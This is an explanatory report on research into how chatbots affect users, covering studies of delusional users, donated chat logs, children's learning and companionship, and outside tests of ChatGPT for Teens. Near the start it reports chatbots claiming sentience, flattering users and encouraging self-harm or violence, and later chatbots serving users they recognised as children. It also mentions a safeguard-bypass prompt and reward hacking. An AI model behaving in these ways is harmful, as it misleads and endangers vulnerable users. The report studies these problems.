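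Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered the user or affirmed their ideas. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 17% in one place and a third in another.

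The researchers could correct some of Gemini's mistakes by reading the messages, which nobody could do in Anthropic's pilot. Gemini flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts by the user. Two researchers read them all and rejected 51. With only Gemini's total, they would have reported 62% more such messages than the 82 they confirmed.

However, the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so the study can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users, or whether chatbots flatter deluded users more than they flatter others. The researchers have published their labelling tool, and the *Bowling with ChatGPT* team could run it on the histories of its 300 more typical users to find out.

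WildChat is more useful for studying what people type than for studying the people themselves. Nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation, and only 837 out of 2.6 million would have been active enough for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the collection, acknowledges that WildChat's users are disproportionately software developers and other technical people, and warns that anonymity may affect what they write. Someone might well use a free, anonymous chatbot for things they would rather not type into their own account. According to Nicholas, WildChat users who tried a publicly available prompt for getting round the models' safeguards succeeded 70% of the time. That finding is valuable, but the collection is a poor guide to how often ordinary ChatGPT users try such prompts.

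### Who chooses to donate

Only 21% of the people in the Character.AI study donated any chats. Because everyone had completed the survey, Zhang and colleagues could compare the donors with the rest. With other characteristics held equal, donors were more likely to be single, confided more in chatbots and reported lower well-being. The paper's table shows that donors also used chatbots less intensively, with each one-point rise on the intensity scale associated with 43% lower odds of donating, although the researchers write in the text that donors were heavier users.

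To correct for these differences, they used a method named after the economist James Heckman. It first estimates how likely each person was to donate, based on characteristics the researchers know for everyone. It then adds a term to the analysis of well-being:

expected well-being of a donor = prediction from the donor's characteristics + c × λ

The number λ is large for donors who seemed unlikely to donate and close to zero for those who seemed almost certain to. An unlikely donor presumably had a reason for donating that the researchers did not measure. If unlikely donors are unhappier than their characteristics predict, c is negative. Researchers using the method then infer that the unmeasured reasons for donating tend to go with unhappiness, and adjust the results for this.

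That inference requires assuming that the unmeasured influences on donating and on well-being follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, so that they are related in the same way throughout the sample. This assumption could fail if, for example, mild unhappiness makes people more willing to share their chats but severe distress makes them refuse.

The method is much more reliable when something affects whether people donate but has no other connection with their well-being. Researchers could arrange this by offering a random half of participants $10 for their chats and the other half $30. The larger payment would bring in some people who would have refused $10, and researchers could see how these more reluctant donors differed.

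Zhang and colleagues offered everyone the same $20. They used age, gender, relationship status and time on Character.AI to estimate how likely people were to donate, then used the same four factors to predict well-being. The correction therefore relied almost entirely on the assumed bell-shaped distribution. It also left out how intensively people used chatbots and how much they confided in them, although the researchers' comparison had linked both to donating.

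Even a perfect correction for who donated would not cover what they donated, since participants chose which conversations to share.

An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Suppose a chatbot has 800 light users and 200 heavy users. Distress is more common among the heavy users, who are also less willing to donate their conversations. In case A, distressed heavy users are as willing to donate as other heavy users. In case B, they are less willing.

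| Invented example | Users | Distressed users | Donors | Distressed donors, case A | Distressed donors, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Heavy users | 200 | 80 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 220 | 28 (12.7%) | 24 (10.9%) |
| Estimate after weighting | | | | 16% | 12% |

A researcher who counted the donors in case A without weighting them would report that 12.7% of users were distressed, when the true figure is 16%. Weighting can correct this. Each light donor stands for four users and each heavy donor for ten, so the researcher multiplies the 20 distressed light donors by 4 and the 8 distressed heavy donors by 10, which gives the correct total of 160 distressed users. In case B the same weights give only 120, or 12%, and the researcher could not detect the error from the donated chats. To calculate the weights, the researcher also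 needs to know that a fifth of all users are heavy users, which usually only the company knows.

Donated chats can also overstate distress. Donors in the Character.AI study were unhappier than similar people who kept their chats private.

### Donation compared with access through the company

Donation lets researchers connect what people typed with what they say about themselves. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that people with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. A donated history can also cover several years of one person's life. Anthropic's partners had neither users' accounts of themselves nor histories of that length.

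Researchers may still depend on the company in smaller ways. *Bowling with ChatGPT* used an OpenAI model to label the chats, partly because OpenAI already had them and the researchers did not want to expose them to another company. OpenAI also supported the study of the 19 harmed users with a gift and free use of its models, though the findings were unflattering to the company.

Donated conversations are much less useful for studying rare problems, because a few hundred donors may include nobody affected. Researchers can look for affected people directly, as they did for the 19 logs, but then they can't estimate how common the problem is.

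Children are mostly absent from this research too. Both the Character.AI study and *Bowling with ChatGPT* recruited adults. Researchers normally need a parent's permission to study someone under 18, so teenagers who are hiding something from their parents are less likely to take part.

Outsiders also can't see what the company was changing or testing while people were chatting. Zhang and colleagues had chats spanning more than two years but did not know whether Character.AI had changed its moderation rules in that time. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken exchanges and 13.7% of others. The researchers suggest that speaking encourages people to do so, but the randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT gives reason to doubt this.

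Researchers who want to run experiments can build their own chatbot. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, built an imitation of Character.AI with characters based on 500 popular ones. For a week, 102 adults used it and answered short questions about their mood as they chatted, then went a week without it. Participants who had started out depressed, lonely or anxious tended to feel better while using it, but some had worse symptoms of depression after the week without it. The researchers excluded people with serious mental-health conditions, for whom the risks may be greatest. They also had no comparison group that kept using the chatbot or never started, so they could not tell whether the chatbot, its withdrawal or something else was responsible. Because they have their own platform, they could assign people to such groups in a later study.

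Donated chats contain information about people who never agreed to take part. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* mentioned details about family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges. A woman who donates her chats can't consent on behalf of the sister whose miscarriage she described. The researchers keep the chats on secure servers, share them with nobody and will delete them within three years of finishing the project. This protects the people mentioned but prevents other researchers from checking the results. WildChat's creators used software to remove personal details and then published the conversations. Anyone can check research based on them, but any personal details the software missed are now public.

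### Proposals for larger collections

In 2024 Nicholas recommended that AI companies build a tool that lets users send their chats directly to approved researchers. Users would see exactly what they were sharing and could withdraw their permission at any time. The companies would screen researchers to keep out impostors, and neutral outsiders would help choose projects. The companies would have no right to approve the findings.

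Nicholas also asked companies to report how people use chatbots for high-risk purposes such as medical advice, and to experiment with sharing data themselves. Nicholas wanted social media companies to let people export their conversations with the chatbots in their apps. Legislators were asked to encourage the reports and to protect researchers who collect chats with users' permission, even if a company's terms forbid it.

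Companies have since adopted parts of this. In August 2024, ChatGPT was the only one of five leading chatbots that let people download their conversations. Claude and Gemini now do too. OpenAI has published a study of what people use ChatGPT for, as well as estimates of how many users are in distress, and Anthropic has run its pilot. But the companies have mostly decided for themselves what to report and when. Donating is also still awkward, and in 2026 the Center for Humane Technology was calling for a button that would let users give their chats to trusted researchers.

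The Center wants to pursue two plans at once. Under the first, AI companies would create a shared system that lets researchers put the same question to all of them. It would resemble Sentinel, which the American drug regulator uses to monitor the safety of medicines. In Sentinel, hospitals and insurers keep their patients' records and send back only the answers to researchers' queries. The Center says researchers currently need contacts inside an AI company even to ask for access.

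A shared system would make access fairer and allow comparisons between companies, but the companies would have to agree to it. It would also be harder to build than Sentinel, because medical records contain standard codes for diagnoses and prescriptions, whereas it would need an AI model to infer whether someone in a chat was lonely. Researchers would be unable to check the model's output for errors, as they were in Anthropic's pilot, unless they could read at least some of the conversations.

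The second plan doesn't need the companies' cooperation. The Center imagines a larger and better-run version of WildChat. It criticises WildChat for relying heavily on obsolete models and for uncertainty about where the chats came from and why people donated them. The Center's examples include UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and is open to approved researchers around the world, and the European Genome-phenome Archive, which releases genetic and medical data only for uses that fit the donors' consent.

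A collection that large would make rare problems much easier to study. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which would be about 750 people in a random sample of half a million. But volunteers are not a random sample, as the Center acknowledges. For example, only about 5.5% of the people UK Biobank invited agreed to join, and they were healthier on average than other people their age.

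Companies could help with this without sharing any conversations. If the usage reports that Nicholas proposed included the number of users in each age group and how much time they spent chatting, researchers could weight donated chats to match, as in case A of the example. Weighting would not solve the problem in case B, where the most distressed people refuse to donate. Randomly varying the payment offered could help researchers estimate how large that problem is, provided the money persuades some of those people to take part.

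The Center's plans are at an early stage. In its 2026 article, it asked researchers to fill in a form about the data they need, and it intends to use their answers to design the system.

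## What is known about chatbots and child development

OpenAI and MIT excluded minors from their studies, Anthropic requires its users to be adults, and the largest collections of donated chats came from people over 18. Kate Blocker, who directs research at Children and Screens, an American nonprofit concerned with digital media and child development, spoke to Vanian for the March 2026 article on Meta's court losses. According to TechDefused, she said AI companies study how their models behave and whether the models do what their developers intend, but there is "a significant gap in research" on how chatbots and digital assistants affect children's development. She added that the public can see too little of how AI products affect people.

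Blocker gave no figures. Several groups have tried to count research or disclosure of this kind, and their counts support her only in part.

### Attempts to measure the gap

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies' safety research was increasingly about training models to behave as intended and testing them before release.

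The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that appear once people use a product. They credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. Counted this way, the companies had published six papers on what the researchers call behavioural topics, and the universities had published 16. None dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

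This supports the claim that such research is scarce, but it doesn't show that companies neglect it more than universities do. The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, and behavioural topics made up about 0.4% of the total for both groups.

The search also missed a lot. For behavioural topics, the search words were variants of "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward hacking". Reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, has nothing to do with users. No search word referred to children, loneliness, learning or friendship. OpenAI and MIT published their studies of emotional dependence in March 2025, the last month the count covered, and it seems to have missed them. A psychologist's paper on "voice assistants" or "smart toys" might not have entered the collection, because papers had to mention terms such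 as "language model" or "GPT". The six universities did not include Harvard, where several researchers study children and AI.

Paper counts also leave out research that companies keep to themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose, with two people scoring independently. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Companies were particularly secretive about how people use their models, what effects the models have, training data and computing power.

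Some of the fall reflects a harder test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers had tightened others. Only seven companies filled in their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The choice of indicators is a bigger problem for Blocker's claim than the trend. Twelve of them cover usage and impact, including the number of users, the countries they live in, the largest business customers and an assessment of the model's benefits. None covers how many users are children or whether anyone has studied their well-being, so a company could get all 12 points without knowing either. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored highest, with 95 out of 100.

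Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. It found that the public has more information than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms are. One exception is sexual abuse images of children that people upload or generate, which companies report. American law requires online services to report such material when they find it, but no comparable law requires them to report that a child has become dependent on a chatbot.

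In interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), developers said they gave low priority to disclosures about matters such as costs and the workers who moderate content, unless these disclosures helped to sell the product or satisfied a regulator. Companies would probably treat research on children the same way, which may explain their silence about it.

The claim that only 5.26% of published research explored how AI affects the way children form relationships and attachments is poorly supported. It appears in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, and the figure comes from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, where Murphy-Reuter works. The Lab's *AI in Early Childhood* reviewed just over 30 documents, which it describes as policy and advocacy papers. They contained guidance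 about AI and children, not studies of children.

The Lab divided the documents' contents into four subjects. Privacy, bias and safety took up 65.79%, child development 19.3%, teaching children about AI 9.65%, and relationships and attachment 5.26%. No total between 30 and 39 documents could produce all four percentages. The smallest total that fits is 114, divided into 75, 22, 11 and 6, so the Lab was probably counting passages or recommendations. If so, the widely cited 5.26% represents six items in a set of policy papers. It shows that people who write guidance pay little attention to attachment, but finding out how much research exists would require a search of psychology journals.

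The evidence therefore supports what Blocker says about what companies publish, but nobody has properly measured the rest of her claim. A better count would cover databases of psychology, education and medicine as well as computer science, and include every study of under-18s who used a chatbot. It would list the participants' ages, how long the researchers followed them and who funded each study.

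### Young children, voice assistants and toys

The best evidence of a benefit for young children comes from reading. Adults help children follow a story by stopping to ask questions about it, a practice called dialogic reading. Ying Xu, now at Harvard, and colleagues tested whether a machine could do the same. They randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from either an adult or a voice assistant, with or without questions. The questions helped children understand the story about as much when the assistant asked them as when the adult did. Children who were asked questions also talked more about the story and less about other things.

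That study appeared in 2022, before chatbots based on large language models were common. The assistant followed the researchers' script, so it could not depart from the story or make up facts. Lauren Girouard, who studies children and technology at Harvard and the University of Michigan, told PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026) that children can learn information from technology by preschool age. That does not establish whether they learn equally well from a toy that generates its own replies.

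Researchers at the University of Cambridge looked for studies of AI toys and early development and found only seven, all published between 2019 and 2022. Just one of the toys, a robot that reads with children, was on sale. The team then watched 14 children and their parents play with a talking toy called Gabbo, which sometimes could not tell parent from child. Observing 14 families is a good way to find unexpected problems, but it can't show how common they are or whether they matter a year later.

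Shah and Murphy-Reuter give the example of two children in one household, aged five and six, who named their AI toy Gremmy and put it to bed beside their stuffed animals. When its battery ran low, the toy told one of them to find a charger, without suggesting asking an adult, and the five-year-old began searching the house. A company that tested the toy's replies for rude or dangerous content could easily have approved this reply.

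Psychologists' deeper concern is about what they call serve and return, in which a baby babbles, a parent answers, and the baby tries again. These exchanges help children learn language and manage their emotions. An AI toy can now respond to a child, which a doll or a television character could not, but it has no needs of its own. It never gets tired or hurt, so a child doesn't have to notice its feelings or make up with it after a quarrel. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for an effect, but they can't tell from the theory how large it is, or whether a child who spends half an hour a day with a toy and the other waking hours with people loses anything.

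*Chatbots' new job* (Axios, July 2025) reported that no long-term studies of chatbots' effects on young children existed. Scott Kollins, a psychologist at the family-software company Aura, worried that chatbots could disrupt development more than other screens do, but conceded that this was "all conjecture" so far. A study begun that week could have followed children for less than a year and a half by December 2026.

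Short experiments can still show how children treat chatbots. Kim Astor and Gustaf Gredebäck of Uppsala University in Sweden, working with two independent researchers, gave children aged six and eight a list of 21 questions. For each question, a child could phone a parent in a nearby room or ask ChatGPT, which spoke through a tablet. Only the source the child picked would answer. According to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), the children chose ChatGPT more often than their parent for questions about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot without speaking.

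The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they searched the data for a surprising result. But the children were in a laboratory with an unfamiliar talking tablet, and they could talk to their parents at home any time. Some may have found it awkward to ask their mother a question about staring. The experiment measured whom the children asked, not whether the answers were good or whether the children understood people better afterwards.

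### School-age children and learning

Studies of learning have gone further, because schools can assign pupils at random and measure the results clearly with an exam. Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues studied almost a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only their textbook and notes. A second group also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version that used teachers' notes to give hints instead of answers.

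During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only textbooks, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, apparently because they had let it do the work for them. Those who had received hints did about as well as the textbook group, despite their much higher practice scores.

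A company that looked only at its logs would have seen a benefit instead of harm, because the logs would show thousands of correctly solved problems and presumably many satisfied users. Outside researchers found the harm because they controlled who used which chatbot and tested everyone after taking the chatbots away.

Another trial had a more positive result. World Bank researchers evaluated an after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then based on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. After six weeks their English was 0.23 standard deviations better than that of students without the programme, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. But the comparison group went home after school, so the researchers couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra lessons with a teacher.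 They would have needed a third group that had the same lessons without the chatbot.

Google, with the British education company Eedi, has also tested AI tutoring on 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. An AI model drafted messages to pupils who were stuck on mathematics problems, and the human tutors supervising it approved about three-quarters of its drafts with little or no change. Pupils helped by the supervised AI solved 66% of the first problems they met on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils helped by a human tutor alone.

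An AI company published this user-level research on children, so Blocker's contrast is overstated if it implies that companies do none. But the research concerned a product that Google hoped schools would adopt, and a good result would help persuade them. Even with unbiased researchers, companies have a commercial reason to measure mathematics scores and little commercial reason to measure whether a fourteen-year-old has stopped seeing her friends. OpenAI, which has built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, has also paid for outside research on that age group.

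The trials lasted weeks at most, so they don't show what happens to a child who gets homework help from a chatbot every evening for five years. None measured patience, curiosity or the ability to decide what to do without hints.

### Adolescents and companionship

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites surveys in which about two-thirds of American teenagers said they used chatbots and around three in ten said they used them daily. In a British survey of 1,000 children aged nine to 17, 64% had used one. Thirty-five percent of the children said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or a disability or health condition that required professional help.

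Blocker contributed to Neugnot-Cerioli's report, so Blocker's account is not independent support for her claim, but it is the clearest explanation of why adolescence might be different. Between about 13 and 18, people turn from their parents towards friends their own age, who disagree with them, embarrass them and sometimes reject them. When someone laughs at a serious remark or is hurt by a joke meant kindly, the teenager learns from the unexpected reaction. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees would provide fewer such corrections.

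The same reasoning suggests that chatbots could also help. A shy teenager could rehearse an apology with a chatbot before making it to a friend, or ask about something too embarrassing to raise with an adult. In an American survey of about a thousand people aged 12 to 21, roughly 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and more than nine in ten of those said it had helped. This is good evidence that young people like the advice, but like the respondents to Instagram's surveys, they can't know how they would have felt without it.

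*I am here for you* (2025) examined which children prefer a friendly chatbot. Researchers showed 284 pairs of parents and children, the children aged 11 to 15, two conversations about an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot spoke warmly, like a friend. In the other, it gave similar help but made clear that it was not human. The children more often preferred the friendly chatbot, and rated it as more trustworthy but about equally helpful. Those who preferred it tended to have worse relationships with family and friends and to be more stressed and anxious.

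The children read the conversations but did not take part in them, so the experiment shows attraction, not harm. It does suggest that teenagers, like adults, may turn to companion chatbots because they are already unhappy.

Studies that follow the same teenagers over time can show what changed first. Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents in China, with an average age of about 13, twice over six months. The proportion who were dependent on AI by the researchers' measure rose from 17% to 24%. Adolescents who had mental health problems at the start were more likely to become dependent later, but those who were dependent at the start were not more likely to develop mental health problems.

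This study is the strongest evidence so far against the simplest claim, that chatbots make healthy teenagers ill. But it covered only six months and relied on the adolescents' own reports. The researchers also asked about AI in general, so homework help and a simulated girlfriend could count equally. Companion chatbots have become more capable and more common since the study came out in 2024.

Two studies of companion apps used designs that researchers could adapt for teenagers. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who kept using AI for companionship reported lower well-being in the second survey, and spending less time with other people statistically accounted for some of the connection. But 63% of participants did not return for the second survey. If those who had made new friends were less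 interested in answering questions about a chatbot they no longer used, the results would make users' outcomes look worse than they were.

The other, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), was a randomised trial in which people either chatted with Replika or played word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and the chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or their relationships with other people. People who wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on how they dealt with others. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

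The word games give the comparison group something to do for the same amount of time without a chatbot, which solves a problem the OpenAI and MIT trial had. But with only about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would usually miss any effect smaller than roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, so a companion chatbot could have an effect several times that size and the trial might well miss it.

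### Why there is so little evidence

Researchers who study minors normally need a parent's permission, the child's own agreement, and often a school's agreement as well. An ethics committee also has to decide whether the study is safe. It will probably refuse to let researchers give a companion chatbot to 13-year-olds who don't have one, because the chatbot might harm them, although a company can release the same chatbot to millions of 13-year-olds without a committee's approval.

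Researchers can still run experiments. They can ask children who already use a chatbot to use it less, or compare two versions when nobody knows which is better. Either is much easier to defend than introducing chatbots to children who don't use them.

Companies' records are less useful than they should be because the ages in them are unreliable. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether chatbots can tell when they are talking to a child. The researchers wrote messages suitable for ages five, seven, nine and 11, with spelling to match, and added some for teenagers and adults. Some messages included the user's age or school year, while others contained clues, such as a question about subtracting three from ten or a mention of Peppa Pig. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers used software to send these messages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity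 in 1,050 experiments, and then to ask each chatbot to guess the user's age.

When users stated their age, the chatbots estimated it correctly 93% to 99% of the time. When they had only clues, they were correct 19% of the time at first and 42% after more clues. All five companies prohibited children under 13 from using their chatbots, although Google allows it through parent-supervised accounts. Even so, none of the chatbots blocked a user they had identified as a child. Some denied that the user was a child while replying in childish language.

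The experiments were short, averaging fewer than five exchanges and about five minutes each, so they would not have detected restrictions that a company might impose after analysing an account for several weeks. OpenAI and Character.AI have announced systems that estimate whether users are under 18. The researchers also had to invent the messages, because they knew of no collection of real conversations between children and chatbots. A real seven-year-old may reveal more or less about their age than the invented messages did.

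Wrong ages would distort any study of children that relied on company records, and American law makes the problem worse. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a company that actually knows a user is under 13 must get a parent's consent before collecting the child's data, and must delete any data it holds without that consent. A company can avoid these requirements by not knowing which users are under 13, and the deletions remove records that researchers would need.

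The law is worth keeping because it protects children from having companies build files on them. With a parent's consent, though, a company may keep the records and a researcher may study them. Google's supervised accounts are the obvious place to begin, because a parent has already confirmed the child's age. Families who set up these accounts probably supervise their children more closely than most, so the results would apply best to the children least at risk.

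Long-term effects are also hard to study because the products can change before the effects appear. A friendship can take years to form, and an effect on someone's ability to keep a job or a marriage might take twenty years to appear. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for about 15 months. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so a study of those conversations that began that spring could have covered less than a year of them.

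Researchers can reduce this difficulty by studying features that are likely to last, such as whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, expresses affection or disagrees with the user. A finding about affection would still be useful after the company replaced the model. To study these features, researchers need to know which version each child used on which date, and only the company has a full record of that.

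### A study of friendships at ages 13 to 15

To find out whether using a companion chatbot changes teenagers' friendships, researchers could recruit whole year groups of 13-year-olds through schools and question them every six months until they were 15. Each pupil would name their closest friends, and a friendship would count only if both pupils named each other. This is more reliable than asking teenagers how many friends they have, since lonely teenagers may exaggerate. Pupils would also report how often they saw friends in person and what they did after their last quarrel. The question about quarrels would test the theory that chatbots deprive teenagers of practice at making up with friends.

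If chatbots take time away from friends, a pupil's chatbot use should rise before their friendships decline. If lonely teenagers turn to chatbots, their friendships should decline first. Both processes could occur in the same person, and a move to a new school might raise chatbot use and weaken friendships at the same time, so observation alone would not be enough to establish the cause.

The researchers could therefore run an experiment within the larger study. They would find pupils who already spent more than half an hour a day on companion conversations and, with their parents' permission, randomly limit half of them to 15 minutes a day for one school year. Homework help would stay unlimited. So would help in a crisis, because some people may rely on the chatbot. When Deng and colleagues had adults stop using their imitation of Character.AI for a week, some had worse symptoms of depression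 afterwards. The researchers would need to check on pupils regularly and remove the limit for anyone who got worse.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, with the usual standard of evidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate formula is:

participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people, or roughly 3,140 in total. If the same share dropped out as in the year-long study of Character.AI users, the researchers would have to start with about 8,400. For an effect of 0.06, which Allcott's team measured for Facebook, they would need about 8,700 people to finish. Measuring everyone's friendships at the start and adjusting for them would reduce these numbers considerably.

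Friendship complicates the comparison because a limit on one child can also affect a friend. If Amy has a limit and spends the time this frees up with Ben, who has none, both of them gain and the difference between the groups shrinks. Researchers could avoid most of this by giving the limit to heavy users in some schools and not in others. This design would need more participants, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another.

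Some of the necessary information could come from questionnaires and donated chats. The rest would have to come from the companies.

| Data from the company | Why the researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Each participant's recorded age, and whether the user typed it, a parent confirmed it or software estimated it | To compare it with the school's records and find out how often the company is wrong |
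| Start and end times of conversations | To measure use without relying on memory, including use late at night |
| The category of each conversation, with the classifier's instructions and its error rates for teenagers | To separate companionship from homework |
| The model, personality settings and memory features on each account, by date, and any product experiment that included it | To distinguish changes in the teenager from changes in the chatbot |
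| Warnings, parental alerts, limits and account closures | To see whether someone stopped by choice |
| Total numbers of users aged 13 to 15, by age and hours of use | To judge how far the volunteers differ from other users |

The company could classify the conversations on its own computers, as Anthropic did in its pilot, instead of handing them all over. It could then let the researchers read a sample from pupils who had agreed to this and whose parents had too. The sample matters because teenagers' slang and jokes could easily mislead a classifier tested on adults.

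Teenagers often use more than one chatbot, so a limit on one app might send them to another. Records from a single company would then suggest a fall in overall chatbot use that had not occurred. The researchers would want similar records from several companies, or at least the phone's report of how long each app was open. The research foundation in Meta's settlement might supply some data on what happens on Instagram, if its directors choose to study friendship.

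Researchers don't need a company's permission to begin the school surveys. Parents could set the 15-minute limit with the controls built into most phones, though these would also block homework help in the same app, and a teenager could switch to a laptop. Starting without the companies would give researchers a record of the pupils' friendships from age 13, which they couldn't collect once the pupils are 15.

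## ChatGPT for Teens: outside tests and company-funded research

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode with restrictions and study features for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company switches it on for users if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The estimate is based partly on the topics people discuss and the times of day they use the app. Adults mistaken for teenagers can leave the mode by proving their age to an outside company.

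The mode limits content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex. OpenAI's rules also bar the chatbot from using romantic language with teenagers, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can block the app at certain hours, and only they can receive alerts in some high-risk situations, such as signs of suicidal thinking.

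OpenAI released little evidence with the product. It added tests for under-18s to its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, but these tests measure the model's replies to difficult prompts against OpenAI's own standards. The announcement mentions promising early results on students' performance with Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers, but includes no figures. It also omits how many parents had linked accounts and how often alerts were false alarms.

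### The same prompts before and after the launch

In July, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, began testing ChatGPT with accounts registered to invented teenagers. It repeated the same prompts after the launch, sending more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

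For the part on mental health, three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts should lead the chatbot to suggest outside help. Testers then sent these prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts and recorded what each reply contained.

| Content of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
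| Gave a hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

With 201 prompts, the drop from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. The fall in replies naming a hotline is harder to attribute to chance, and most of it came from a few subjects. The share fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on drugs and alcohol. The reviewers considered much of what the chatbot said in a crisis clinically sound, and sometimes better than before.

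Common Sense acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not be responsible for the differences. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped distinguish these explanations, since a change in the model alone would probably have affected those accounts too. The organisation also did not check how often its testers agreed.

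Other findings depend less on judgement. When a parent schedules study hours, the app adds "@study" to the start of the teenager's messages, but the teenager can delete it. With Study mode off, ChatGPT usually suggested turning it on but still completed all 80 homework assignments. Before the launch, it completed about 80% of assignments. This weakness is worth fixing because students in the Turkish mathematics trial whose chatbot gave them answers did worse on a later exam.

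Testers also spent seven days pretending to be young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty and summer camp, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen mode. The software may need more than a week to estimate a user's age, but this should be easy when the user says they are 13.

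### Who gets an alert

Outsiders can test the alerts without OpenAI's help by checking a linked parent's inbox. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) used this method on the earlier parental controls in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. Trained testers typed into a child's account while monitoring the parent's inbox.

Common Sense created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and had testers explicitly discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Two alerts did arrive after the launch for an account with weeks of test conversations, each within an hour of testing on one of these subjects. Common Sense concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

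Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the result on the older account sound worse than it was. The psychiatrists thought only 251 of the 450 prompts warranted outside help, and few parents would want 251 emails. A fairer criticism is that neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no more alerts came as the testers kept discussing the same subjects.

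Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. OpenAI also told Common Sense that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and then added this to its help pages. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less than that and others for longer. Common Sense stood by its interpretation but did not say how many accounts were in each group.

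That number matters because even if six accounts had been linked for long enough, a system that alerted parents in 40% of such cases would still send no alerts for any of them about one time in 20. Besides having less history, the new accounts were free, while the older one was paid. A better test would link every account a day in advance, use the same type of subscription for all of them, give half of them several weeks of ordinary homework chats and then send identical messages from every account.

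### The test with 49 harmful answers

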